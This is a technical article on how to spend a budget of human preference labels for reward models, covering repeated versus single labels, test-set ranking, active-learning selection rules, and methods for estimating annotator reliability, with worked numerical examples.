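The gain may have come from the choice of items as much as from the number of labels. Nearly all the single-label items came from the original training data, while the ten-label items came from the same pool of disputed sentences as the test items and were labelled by the same group of annotators. In the team's largest MNLI experiment, accuracy against the ChaosNLI majority rose from 60.4% to 69.1%, but accuracy against the original labels fell from 67.0% to 64.6%. This suggests the model was adapting to the new annotators' judgements. A control with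 single labels on ChaosNLI items would have helped separate the effect of item choice from the effect of label count.

As in the experiment with automated judges, temperature scaling produced much of the improvement. In the largest experiment, it reduced the distance from 0.308 to 0.233 without retraining, about two thirds of the improvement from training on ten-label items. But it made the model less confident about every item, including those on which people agreed. Training on multiple labels produced a mix of confident and uncertain predictions that looked more like the human votes, although the predictions were on average more uncertain than the votes.

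Zhang and colleagues also tried a much smaller budget of 1,000 labels, with one label on each of 1,000 items or two on each of 500. With two labels per item, the model's distance from the vote shares on SNLI items fell from 0.358 to 0.336, and its accuracy against the new majority rose from 60.2% to 61.4%, a small gain for a test of 500 items. The single labels may again have come from the original training data, which would make this comparison unfair too. The team does not claim that two labels are better in general, since models also benefit from more varied examples.

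In the paper's other task, naming the types that a phrase belongs to, a second label helped more clearly. With 500 labels in total, the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds, rose from 15.4 to 16.8 when 200 of the examples had two labels. But in this task a second label adds another correct answer. The Inca celebration Inti Raymi is an event, a festival and a ritual, so an annotator who writes "festival" doesn't contradict one who writes "ritual". The result therefore doesn't carry over to a choice between A and B.

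Repeated labels are easier to justify when they correct mistakes. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled noise to the labels of the MNIST handwritten digits. The more noise they added, the more it helped to relabel old examples instead of labelling new ones. However, every digit has a correct label, unlike a preference comparison on which annotators are evenly divided.

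A more direct test for reward models would be to divide one budget of human labels in several ways, perhaps one, two, five and ten per comparison, drawn at random from a single pool. The developer would train the same reward model with the same loss and number of updates for each split, then test it on new comparisons that each have many labels. Li and colleagues varied the number of labels without using human annotators. Zhang and colleagues had people label the comparisons but did not keep the pool fixed.

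### Ranking two models on a test set

Developers also have to divide a budget when they build a test set, and here the theory is clearer. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, study how to identify the more accurate of two binary classifiers using only noisy labels. They prove that, for this purpose, it is best to collect one label on each of as many items as possible. Many benchmarks instead collect several labels per item and keep the majority label.

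A simplified calculation shows why. Items on which both classifiers give the same answer can't help to rank them, so consider only the others, where exactly one of the two is right. Say the better classifier is right on 55% of these items and each label is correct with probability 0.7. A single label then favors the better classifier with probability

0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.52

Taking the majority of three labels, which is correct 78% of the time, raises this probability to 0.528 but uses three times as many labels. The results with 3,000 labels are as follows.

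| Labels per item | Items | Chance that an item's label favors the better classifier | Chance of ranking them wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.520 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.528 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 600 | 0.534 | 4.9% |

The better labels don't make up for having fewer items. The calculation uses a normal approximation, while the proof in *Don't Label Twice* uses Cramér's theorem, which describes how quickly the chance of a misleading average shrinks as the sample grows. The result also fits the square-root rule, under which one label per item is best when items are free.

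*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in human ratings. It measured stability by how often two studies would rank the same systems in the same order. Studies with one rating per item were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per item on half as many documents.

The theorem applies to reward models, because a reward model that picks the better of two responses is a classifier with two possible answers. However, the calculation above assumes that labels are equally reliable whichever classifier is right, which may not be true of disputed comparisons. Suppose two reward models disagree on 100 comparisons. The first picks the more popular response on 60 of them, where annotators split 55 to 45, and the second picks it on the other 40, where they split 95 to 5. If the majority's choice counts as correct, the first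 model is right on 60 comparisons and the second on 40. But with one random label per comparison, the first model would match about 35 labels and the second about 65.

More single-label comparisons of the same kind would only confirm the second result. Both rankings are valid, but they measure different things. Majority labels measure how often a model picks the more popular response, while single labels measure how often it picks the response that a randomly chosen annotator prefers. If the developer wants to know how often a model picks the more popular response, and many comparisons are close, collecting one label per comparison can give the wrong ranking however large the test set is.

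### When the test measures the spread of opinion

The case for many labels per item comes mainly from tests of how well a model reproduces disagreement. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the group behind the DICES simulations described above, examines whether a fixed number of ratings is better spread over many items with few ratings each (the forest) or concentrated on fewer items that many people rate (the trees).

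The team fitted a simulator to five sets of human ratings, including toxic comments, unsafe conversations and tweets about jobs. As in the DICES simulations, model A's ratings followed the human distribution, while model B's included random noise, here between 10% and 40%. The team tried total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 per item, and recorded how reliably a statistical test could tell the two models apart.

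For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and the smallest sufficient set almost always had more than ten ratings per item. The best balance between items and raters per item depended on how the team compared the models with people. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advise developers that more items are generally better for checking whether a model matches the majority, while more raters per item are better for checking whether it reproduces the range of opinion. They add that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

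This seems to contradict Dorner and Hardt, but the two papers measure different things. One of the measures in *Forest vs Tree* is total variation, which adds up the differences between the model's shares of each answer and the human shares. The number of labels affects the value of this measure as well as its precision. Suppose 75% of people choose A on every item. One model chooses A 75% of the time at random, which matches people exactly, and another always chooses A. With the same number of human and model answers per item, their average distances from the human votes are:

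| Answers per item | Model that matches the vote share | Model that always chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With one label per item, the measure wrongly ranks the model that always chooses A higher, and adding a million items would make this ranking more certain. With four labels per item, the ranking is correct but the margin is small, and with a hundred the margin is clear. A developer who uses this measure therefore needs many labels on each item.

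The Brier score can avoid this problem, and a developer can use it because a reward model outputs a probability. As shown earlier, the score splits into the model's squared error and a term for label ambiguity. The ambiguity term is the same for every model tested on the same comparisons, so the model closer to the vote shares has the better expected score, even with one label per comparison. Single labels on many comparisons can therefore show which of two models is closer to the vote shares. Korn and Welty's claim that more raters are the only way to capture the "total variation" of human opinion is thus too strong as advice for ranking reward models. The developer still needs second labels to measure how far the better model is from the vote shares.

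An earlier paper by Homan, Korn and colleagues, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), reached a similar conclusion using seven datasets. For a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item could make a comparison between two models more reproducible than collecting fewer per item. These results come from simulated models whose faults the researchers chose. The best number could differ for two real reward models that make different kinds of mistake.

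The best number of raters per item also rises when the same people rate many items. In the later study of DICES and toxic comments, Pandita and colleagues compared simulations that did and did not track each rater's behavior across items. For a measure based on the average absolute error, tracking raters raised the best number per item from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on toxic comments. Adding raters averages out one person's harshness, which adding more items rated by that person does not do. For preference data, a developer could get part of this benefit by spreading single labels over a large pool of annotators instead of putting more labels on each comparison.

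Multiple labels also matter when the developer wants to sort individual items into types. In *More Labels or Cases?*, Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024) used the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. They assumed that every item has one true answer, which determines how likely annotators are to choose each option. Their model estimated these probabilities from the votes alone and used them to infer each item's answer.

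The model's inferred answer could differ from the majority answer. If 60 people choose "neither", 40 choose "definitely false" and nobody chooses "definitely true", the model infers "definitely false". This is because annotators rarely agree completely when the true answer is "neither", and at least some would probably choose "definitely true". The model gave a different answer for 17% of the items with a majority for "neither".

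Gruber and colleagues then reduced the number of items and the number of labels per item, and checked whether the borders between the three answers stayed in the same place. Two of their tests used 5,000 labels each. With 100 labels on each of 50 items, the borders varied from sample to sample but were about right on average. With 5 labels on each of 1,000 items, they were unstable. With 1,000 items, the borders were already fairly stable at 25 labels per item, and going beyond 50 added little.

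The team recommends collecting more labels per item instead of more items, but its experiment measured how stable the borders were and did not train a model to predict votes on new sentences. Fifty items might be enough to learn how votes cluster around three answers, but they would cover very little of what a reward model has to learn. The assumption of one true answer also suits this dataset unusually well, because the person who wrote each hypothesis had a particular answer in mind. A comparison of two goldfish poems has no such answer, but a model built on that assumption could still assign one.

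## Choosing which comparisons to label again

The budget plans above used randomly drawn comparisons. A developer can instead use the reward model to score every candidate comparison, buy labels for those with the highest scores, retrain the model and repeat. This method, called active learning, works only if the scores identify comparisons where a label would improve the model.

### The trouble with predictions near 0.5

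The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the comparisons whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. These have the highest total uncertainty, which includes both label ambiguity and model uncertainty. The rule therefore selects comparisons where the model lacks data, but also ones where it correctly predicts that people are evenly split.

Relabelling makes this worse. Suppose readers split evenly over the two goldfish poems. After a hundred votes the model would still predict 0.5, so the poems would stay at the top of the list and the rule would select them for the next hundred votes too.

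The alternative is to pick comparisons on which plausible models disagree. In this example, an ensemble of four reward models scored three comparisons. The remainder is the entropy that comes from disagreement among the models.

| Comparison | Members' predictions | Average | Total entropy | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two goldfish poems | 0.48, 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 0.00 bits |
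| Two answers about a tax deadline | 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.88 bits | 0.22 bits |
| Two explanations of the blue sky | 0.96, 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.19 bits | 0.00 bits |

Uncertainty sampling picks the poems, while the disagreement rule picks the tax answers. Let q be the average prediction and v the variance of the members' predictions. If we reweight the members by Bayes' rule after one vote, a vote for A raises the average by v/q, and a vote for B lowers it by v/(1 − q). For the tax answers, v is 0.059, so a vote for A moves the average from 0.70 to 0.78, and a vote for B moves it to 0.50. For the poems, v is 0.0002, so either vote moves the average by 0.0004.

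Items vary in how ambiguous they are. *The Interaction Between Supervised Learning and Crowdsourcing*, a workshop paper that released a dataset with several labels per item, found many items on which annotators strongly agreed and others on which they disagreed completely. Uncertainty sampling would do little harm if items were about equally ambiguous, because ranking them by total uncertainty would then be much the same as ranking them by model uncertainty.

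### An ensemble that did not beat random selection

The disagreement rule needs an ensemble whose members disagree where the model lacks training data. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether ensembles of language reward models do this. They used an existing set of 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random, picked the one it estimated to be most informative and retrieved its recorded label, until it had 4,096 labels.

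The reward models started from one language model with 417 million parameters. Each ensemble member had its own randomly initialised final layer and trained on its own random half of the data. The team compared random selection with three other rules:

- uncertainty sampling
- picking the comparison with the highest variance across the members' predictions
- Thompson sampling, which picks a member at random and follows that member's scores

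Over five runs, none of the three methods was significantly more accurate than random selection. This was surprising because a similar ensemble had earlier helped in about three quarters of a set of simulated robotics tasks and Atari games.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it as a synthetic annotator. Because they knew the exact probability behind every synthetic label, they could measure each prediction's true error. The rank correlation between this error and the variance across the ensemble was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, so the ensemble estimated total uncertainty fairly well but model uncertainty poorly.

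The paper's explanation is that the members all came from one pretrained model and stayed close to it, so they learned the same things and made the same mistakes. Fine-tuning a pretrained model saves labels because the model hardly has to change, but for the same reason the members can't differ much. This is plausible and fits the image classifiers described earlier, whose ensemble gave no sign that its errors had nearly tripled. But the paper did not test an ensemble built from several pretrained models, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

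A correlation of 0.36 is low, but a perfect score was never possible, because an error can be small by luck even where the model is unreliable. Suppose errors follow a normal distribution and are typically three times as large on half the comparisons as on the other half. Even if an ensemble identified the two halves perfectly, its uncertainty estimates would have a rank correlation of only about 0.51 with the actual errors.

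Any rule for choosing comparisons also had little room to do well. Even when trained on the whole dataset, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with the human labels only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gleave and Irving note that summarisation is a narrow task, on which a random sample may already cover most of what there is to learn.

### Avoiding near-duplicates

Later work still selected comparisons by model uncertainty but combined it with different criteria. One problem is that the new labels can be redundant, because developers usually buy them in batches and the comparisons with the highest uncertainty scores are often uncertain for the same reason.

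Suppose ten comparisons all depend on whether people like numbered lists. For each one, half the ensemble's members predict 0.95 for the list and half predict 0.05. Scoring the comparisons separately gives an expected 0.71 bits each, or 7.1 bits for the batch. That total is too high because the members differ on only one yes-or-no question, and its answer can provide at most one bit. After the first label, a second one adds about 0.17 bits.

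Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, favor comparisons with high model uncertainty but add a term for variety, meant to spread the selected prompts as widely as possible across the language model's internal representation of text. They report needing 33% to 68% fewer preference labels on two human datasets, and say the variety term plays a crucial part in avoiding redundant choices. The method depends heavily on how well the language model represents prompts, so it could miss differences that matter to people but that the model doesn't encode.

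Shen and colleagues, whose information formula appeared earlier, use classical experimental design to choose a varied batch. Their preferred rule, D-optimal design, picks the batch that maximises the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. The determinant is large only if the labels constrain the weights in every direction. In the earlier example about length and correctness, a hundred labels on A and B give a determinant of zero, because they leave the two weights undetermined. Fifty labels on A and B plus fifty on the equal-length pair give a determinant of about 88.

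The rule also avoids the trap of even splits. Adding one label to a comparison multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) · s²

where s² is the current variance of the estimated reward gap. If the model already knows the gap well, s² is close to zero and the label adds almost nothing, even on an even split.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules, including random selection, on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each and used each rule to choose from 20,000 possible pairs. They judged the resulting reward models by how well they ranked 500 new responses to each test prompt, and by the quality of the response they ranked first. D-optimal design did best and varied least from run to run, whether or not it accounted for labels from earlier rounds. They report this result as learning curves and don't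 give a percentage of labels saved.

D-optimal design worked better with batches of 125 labels than with batches of 1,000, because it could use each round's answers to choose the next comparisons. Comparing responses to different prompts also made most selection rules more efficient, and uncertainty sampling gained the most. It is unclear whether human annotators would show the same gain, because the labels came from another reward model, which can compare a poem with a tax answer as easily as it compares two poems. People might find such a comparison odd and disagree about it more.

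### Finding the winner of each pair

Zhao and Jun argue that D-optimal design aims at the wrong target if the developer only needs to know which response is better. Their rule compares the width of the confidence interval for the reward gap with the size of the gap. It picks the comparison with the largest value of

half-width of the interval − |estimated gap|

which is the distance by which the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. Here are three comparisons on which the common rules all differ:

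| Comparison | Estimated gap | Half-width | Half-width minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner, poorly measured | 2.00 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| Close, poorly measured | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Nearly tied, well measured | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A rule based only on width would choose the first comparison, although its winner is already known. Uncertainty sampling would choose the third, and Zhao and Jun's rule chooses the second.

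They prove that the saving can be large. In their favor is the case of d unrelated comparisons where one has a small reward gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule based on width spreads its labels almost evenly, so every comparison gets as many as the hardest one needs, and the total grows as d/ε². Under their rule, the total grows as d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Half of the 200 still go to the near-tie, where it hardly matters which response wins.

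The differences were smaller on real data. The team trained a linear reward model on top of a frozen language model, using Anthropic's preference data in batches of 50, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their rule was consistently more accurate than five others, including random selection. D-optimal design did well at first but then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. In a best-of-8 test scored by two other reward models, the new rule had only a small advantage over D-optimal design, and some confidence intervals included zero.

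The two papers' results are compatible because they come from different tests. Shen and colleagues tested how well a model ranks hundreds of responses, where the sizes of the gaps matter, while Zhao and Jun mainly tested how often it picks the winner of a pair.

Zhao and Jun simulated 100 comparisons, 40 of which were near-ties that differed only slightly from one another. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on those 40 and gathered little information about the rest. It did significantly worse than every other rule at determining which response was better.

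### Comparing the uncertainty estimates themselves

Each of these papers uses its own way of estimating uncertainty. *RewardUQ* tested four common methods under one protocol:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the whole language model
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the model and measures how much the reward changes
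- a single linear layer with a Bayesian estimate of the uncertainty in its weights

The main score rewards confident correct choices and penalises confident wrong ones. A method counts as confident in a choice if its reward intervals for the two responses don't overlap.

No method was consistently best. The Bayesian linear layer scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks when both trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons. The starting model and its size made more difference than the method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, though these better starting models had learned from about 26 million preference pairs, some 400 times as many as UltraFeedback has. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

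Calibration was reasonable in most settings, but one of the tests penalises an upper or lower bound only if the observed frequency falls outside it, so a method with very wide intervals would pass. The confidence score compensates for this, because such a method would never produce a confident prediction. Neither measure shows whether a method can distinguish a lack of knowledge from real disagreement among people, because the test set, RewardBench, has one correct answer per comparison.

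*RewardUQ* did not use its estimates to choose what to label, so its results don't show whether any of the four methods would beat random selection. They also neither confirm nor rule out Gleave and Irving's explanation, because both ensembles start from a single pretrained language model, and the members of the one with 20 small networks share everything except the last layers.

### Which experiments could buy a second opinion

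Most of these studies on choosing comparisons provide little evidence about relabelling. Collecting new human labels at every step of an active-learning experiment is slow and expensive, so researchers usually hide the labels of an existing dataset and reveal them on request. If the dataset has only one label per comparison, asking again would return the same label.

| Study | Where the labels came from | Could it buy a second human opinion? |
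|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving, selection test | People, recorded in advance | No |
| Gleave and Irving, correlation test | A reward model | No |
| Melo and colleagues | People, recorded in advance | No |
| Shen and colleagues | A reward model | No |
| Zhao and Jun, preference data | People, recorded in advance | No |
| Zhao and Jun, simulation | Draws from a known probability | Simulated opinions only |
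| *RewardUQ* | Existing datasets, no selection | No |

In such a dataset, an evenly split comparison looks like one with a definite but hard-to-predict answer. The experiments can therefore show that some new comparisons are more useful than others, but not that a second annotator is more useful than a new comparison. The simulation comes closest to testing this, with up to 20,000 labels on 100 comparisons, but its simulated annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

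*ActiveLab* (2023) presents a method for choosing what to label next, including whether to label an old item again, when several imperfect annotators label overlapping sets of items. The method aims to produce an accurate classifier from as few annotations as possible, which assumes that each item has a correct class. It would therefore suit disputes caused by errors better than disputes about taste.

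Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé designed their method for items on which people really do disagree. Their 2023 paper, *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, covers text classification, with hate speech as its main example, rather than comparisons between responses. The method estimates the entropy of the model's prediction and of the annotators' labels for each item, then collects annotations where the two differ most. Because the annotators' entropy is unknown before they label an item, a second model predicts it after training on a small number of items with several labels each.

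Of the three comparisons above, the rule would skip the poems, because the model's entropy of 1 bit matches that of an evenly split population. If the second model predicts that annotators will split 95 to 5 on the tax answers, the entropy of that split is 0.29 bits, compared with the first model's 0.88, so those answers are worth labelling. This is close to the entropy calculation for an ensemble, except that it estimates label ambiguity from annotators' repeated labels instead of the members' predictions.

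The rule also selects some comparisons that uncertainty sampling would miss. If the model predicts 0.97 on a comparison where annotators are likely to split 60 to 40, the entropies are 0.19 and 0.97 bits, and collecting several labels could correct the model's overconfidence. But entropy doesn't depend on which response is preferred. If the model predicts 95% for A when 95% of people prefer B, the two entropies are equal, so the rule would not select that comparison.

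Baumler and colleagues found that ordinary uncertainty-based selection did worse than random selection on tasks with high disagreement, as expected from the trap. Their method needed at least 24% fewer annotations than random selection, on average across several datasets. This result is the best evidence here that a developer can identify in advance which items deserve several human labels. Nobody seems to have run the same test on a reward model, although datasets such as MultiPref, which has four recorded labels per comparison, would allow a small version.

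### When to stop

The evidence supports relabelling a comparison only until new labels stop changing the model's prediction, even if the annotators still disagree. Continued disagreement is not a reason to collect more labels, because an even split will persist however many are added, even when the model already predicts it correctly.

In the earlier vote-counting example, which starts from a uniform prior, the next vote after m evenly split votes moves the estimated vote share by 0.5/(m + 3). That is 7 percentage points after a 2–2 split and less than 1 point after a 24–24 split. A developer who doesn't care about changes that small can stop there, but finding the winner of a near-tie may take many more votes. A reward model that has learned from similar comparisons should settle after fewer votes than this calculation suggests.

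The developer has to check the average prediction after each label, not just after each batch, or else track the ensemble's spread. In the split ensemble described earlier, one vote for A moves the average from 0.50 to about 0.90, and one vote for B then moves it back to exactly 0.50. A developer who bought the two labels together would see no change and stop, although the members still disagree as much as they did at the start.

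With a large reward model, however, one extra label among 50,000 will hardly change any prediction, so the test works better on groups of comparisons. The developer can collect new labels on a random sample of similar disputed comparisons, retrain the model, and measure how much its predictions change on the rest of the group. Retraining with a different random seed also changes predictions a little. If the new labels change them no more than a new seed does, more labels of that kind are probably a waste of money.

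A prediction can also stop changing while it is still wrong, as with the Bradley-Terry model fitted earlier to people with opposite tastes in length. An ensemble whose members all make the same mistake may be just as stable. The developer can detect this with the Brier-score check on held-out second labels. If the squared error is large and relabelling no longer reduces it, the money should go to different comparisons or a different kind of model.

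## Finding and correcting wrong labels

Another label is most useful when a comparison has a checkable answer that some annotators got wrong, as with the garbled sum described earlier. A majority vote is a crude way to settle these disputes because it gives careless annotators as much weight as careful ones. A developer who has many labels from each annotator can estimate how reliable each one is, and may be able to correct some labels without buying new ones.

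### Scoring annotators against one another

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It estimates the true answers and the annotators' reliability together:

1. Guess the true answer to each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Score each annotator by how often they match the guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to annotators with higher scores.
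4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo label the same 100 comparisons, each with one correct answer. Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 70% and Cleo 60%, and their mistakes are independent. The developer sees only the votes. On average, all three agree on 39 comparisons, while Ana is outvoted on 15, Ben on 19 and Cleo on 27. If the developer scores them against the majority, Ana gets 85%, Ben 81% and Cleo 73%.

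Suppose Ben and Cleo outvote Ana on a comparison where both answers were equally likely to be right beforehand. Ben's vote multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by 0.81/0.19, or 4.3, and Cleo's multiplies them by 0.73/0.27, or 2.7. Ana's vote divides them by 0.85/0.15, or 5.7. The odds come to about 2 to 1, so the majority has a 67% chance of being right.

| Votes | Comparisons | Chance the majority is right, first round | After many rounds |
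|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 39 | 98% | 97% |
| Cleo outvoted | 27 | 90% | 93% |
| Ben outvoted | 19 | 78% | 85% |
| Ana outvoted | 15 | 67% | 28% |

When the developer scores the annotators again using these probabilities, Ana gets about 83%, Ben 77% and Cleo 66%. One round changes no labels, but it widens the gap between Ana and Cleo. After many more rounds, the scores settle at the true 90%, 70% and 60%, and the method overturns the majority on the 15 comparisons where Ana disagreed with both Ben and Cleo. In this example, the corrected labels are the same as Ana's and are right on 90 of the 100 comparisons, while majority labels would have been right on 83.

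The calculation assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If Ben and Cleo had misread the guidelines in the same way, they would often agree, and the method would treat their shared mistake as the correct label and lower Ana's score. Later versions relax other assumptions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes one that also estimates how difficult each item is.

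### Annotators who label different comparisons

The developer could score Ana only because Ben and Cleo had labelled the same comparisons. Chatbot users who choose between two answers to their own question can't be scored this way, because nobody else sees the question. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes taking the two answers from different language models, one stronger than the other. A careful user should then favor the stronger model's answers more often than a user who clicks at random.

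Let μ be the share of questions on which people prefer the stronger model's answer, and let η be the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. The user then picks the stronger model with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

A fully attentive user picks the stronger model's answer with probability μ. If μ is 0.6, that user picks it 60% of the time, but so does a user with an attentiveness of only 0.2 if μ is 1. Clicks alone can't distinguish these two cases, however many are collected. In their main analysis, Cai and Li avoid this problem by assuming that μ is known and the same for everyone. They suggest estimating it from a few tens of questions that engineers or language experts label. With 50 such labels, the standard error of μ would be about 7 percentage points, which is large compared with the 10-point difference between 0.6 and 0.5 that the method relies on. A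 careful user who likes the weaker model's style would also look inattentive.

A developer can score each annotator against the predictions of a model trained on everyone's labels, even on comparisons that only one person labelled. This can work if the model has learned from similar comparisons what other annotators tend to choose.

### Reliability scores on MultiPref

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply this idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They assume that every comparison has one true preference, which an annotator records correctly with a probability η specific to that annotator. If the model currently gives the recorded choice a probability p of being the true one, the label is correct with probability

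w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Training then treats w as a soft label, and each annotator's new η is the average w of their labels. Suppose the model gives an annotator's choice a probability of only 0.2. If η is 0.9, w is 0.69 and the label still favors that choice. If η is 0.6, w falls to 0.27 and the label favors the other response.

Cao and colleagues estimated a reliability for each annotator in MultiPref's training split. The split lists 227 annotators, although Zhang and colleagues counted 189. Cao and colleagues tested the trained models with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges how often a model's answers beat reference answers. The table gives win rates adjusted for answer length.

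| Base model | Judge | Ordinary DPO | With reliability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Main judge | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 36.3% | 40.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Main judge | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 30.2% | 32.9% |

The win rate rose in every case, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from identifying unreliable annotators. In another experiment, the same method raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% on a dataset that didn't record who gave each label, so the team treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. The method could still give less weight to surprising labels, but it couldn't identify unreliable annotators. Training on MultiPref with one reliability score shared by all annotators would show how much the individual scores add.

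The gains also depend on the reliability value the method starts with. On the dataset without annotator identities, starting at 0.9 gave a win rate of 35.5%. Starting at 0.99 or 0.75 gave about 31%, which still beat ordinary DPO, but by less than half the margin.

### Careless annotators and minority tastes

The assumption of one true preference makes sense for the garbled sum but not for the goldfish poems. If there is no true preference, an annotator's reliability score measures agreement with what the model has learned from everyone else. An annotator with unusual but consistent taste will get a low score.

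Suppose half of all comparisons have a clear winner and the other half depend on length. Most annotators prefer the longer answer, but a few always choose the shorter one. Once the model has learned the majority's preference, the annotators who prefer short answers agree with it on only half of the comparisons, so their reliability η is about 0.5, the same as for someone who clicks at random. At η = 0.5, the formula gives w = p, so their labels have no effect on training, even where they correctly chose a clear winner. If more than half of the comparisons depended on length, η would fall below 0.5, and a vote for a short answer would count as evidence for the long one.

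Cao and colleagues found that most MultiPref annotators had estimated reliabilities close to 1, but some scored much lower. This low-scoring group appeared with both base models and four starting values for η, so it isn't just a product of the starting assumptions. The paper calls these annotators noisy, but it also describes their labels as systematically inconsistent with the model's preferences, a pattern that a consistent minority taste would also produce.

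AlpacaEval can't settle the question, because a judge that shares the majority's taste will prefer a model that has learned to ignore the minority. Changing the judge helps only if the new one has different tastes, and adjusting for length removes just one taste that the judge and the majority might share. The paper's test of the reliability estimates doesn't settle it either. The team added known amounts of synthetic noise to copies of a dataset, and the estimates tracked the noise closely, but none of the simulated annotators had a different taste.

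The developer can check whether low-scoring annotators are clicking at random or share a preference by comparing their votes. Two people who click at random agree on about half of their shared comparisons, while two people in the example who recognize clear winners and otherwise always choose the shorter answer agree on all of them. MultiPref has four votes per comparison, so this test might need no new labels if enough low-scoring annotators judged the same comparisons.

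### Asking annotators to check their own labels

A more direct way to tell a mistake from a difference in judgement is to ask the person who gave the label. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for 500 sentence pairs from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. Their four annotators were the paper's first author and master's students in computational linguistics. In the first round, each annotator gave every pair one or more labels and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

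The annotators declined to reaffirm 221 (11.4%) of the 1,933 explanations they had written. They withdrew 18% of their "definitely false" labels and 16% of their "definitely true" labels, but only 6% of their "neither" labels. In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called the hypothesis false because the text gives a price of 5 or 6 cents, but later withdrew the label, presumably after noticing that the text gives only a minimum price.

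Much of the disagreement remained after the check. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so many items still had two labels that their annotators stood by. By this study's standard, these disagreements are differences in judgement.

The standard isn't perfect, because some annotators may have given up a defensible label after reading a colleague's better argument, and others may have stood by a mistake. Chew and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that annotators also differed a great deal in how readily they rejected their own work.

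Their reanalysis also shows why disagreement with the consensus is a poor measure of error. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times as high as on other items, but the odds that the annotator later rejected their own label were about a third lower. Part of this contrast may result from how the team identified ambiguous items, because they used the annotations themselves to do so. Still, scoring annotators against the consensus would penalise them most on items where they were more likely than usual to stand by their answers.

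Chew and colleagues suggest a test for whether it is reasonable to assume a single true label. It divides the variation in whether judges accept a label by source: the item, the label's author, the judge, and the pairing of author and judge. If differences between items dominate, some items are hard for everyone and a consensus label is defensible. If certain people consistently accept each other's reasoning, they may share a way of reading the question. The team found both patterns in the VariErr data and concluded that individual readings describe the data better. The evidence for shared readings is thin, because there were only four annotators and four of the 16 pairings were annotators judging their own work.

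### A second look compared with more votes

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested how well different kinds of evidence identify the labels that annotators withdrew. After merging identical labels for each item, they had 878 labels and counted 129 as errors because no annotator who gave the label reaffirmed it. They ranked the labels from most to least suspicious and measured average precision, which is higher when errors are nearer the top and reaches 100 for a perfect ranking.

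| Evidence used for the ranking | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 |
| GPT-4's scores for the explanations | 31.3 |
| Votes of 100 crowd workers | 32.5 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8 |
| Other annotators' approval, averaged per explanation | 42.2 |
| Other annotators' approval, total per label | 46.5 |
| Votes of the four annotators, ties broken by the crowd's votes | 49.8 |
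| Votes of the four annotators, ties broken by a small trained model | 50.4 |

The checks by the other three annotators identified errors better than the votes of a hundred crowd workers. However, the crowd workers were at a disadvantage, because a label counted as an error when annotators changed their minds about it, and the annotators who did the checking came from that same small group. The second round took each annotator about 15 hours, compared with 26 for the first.

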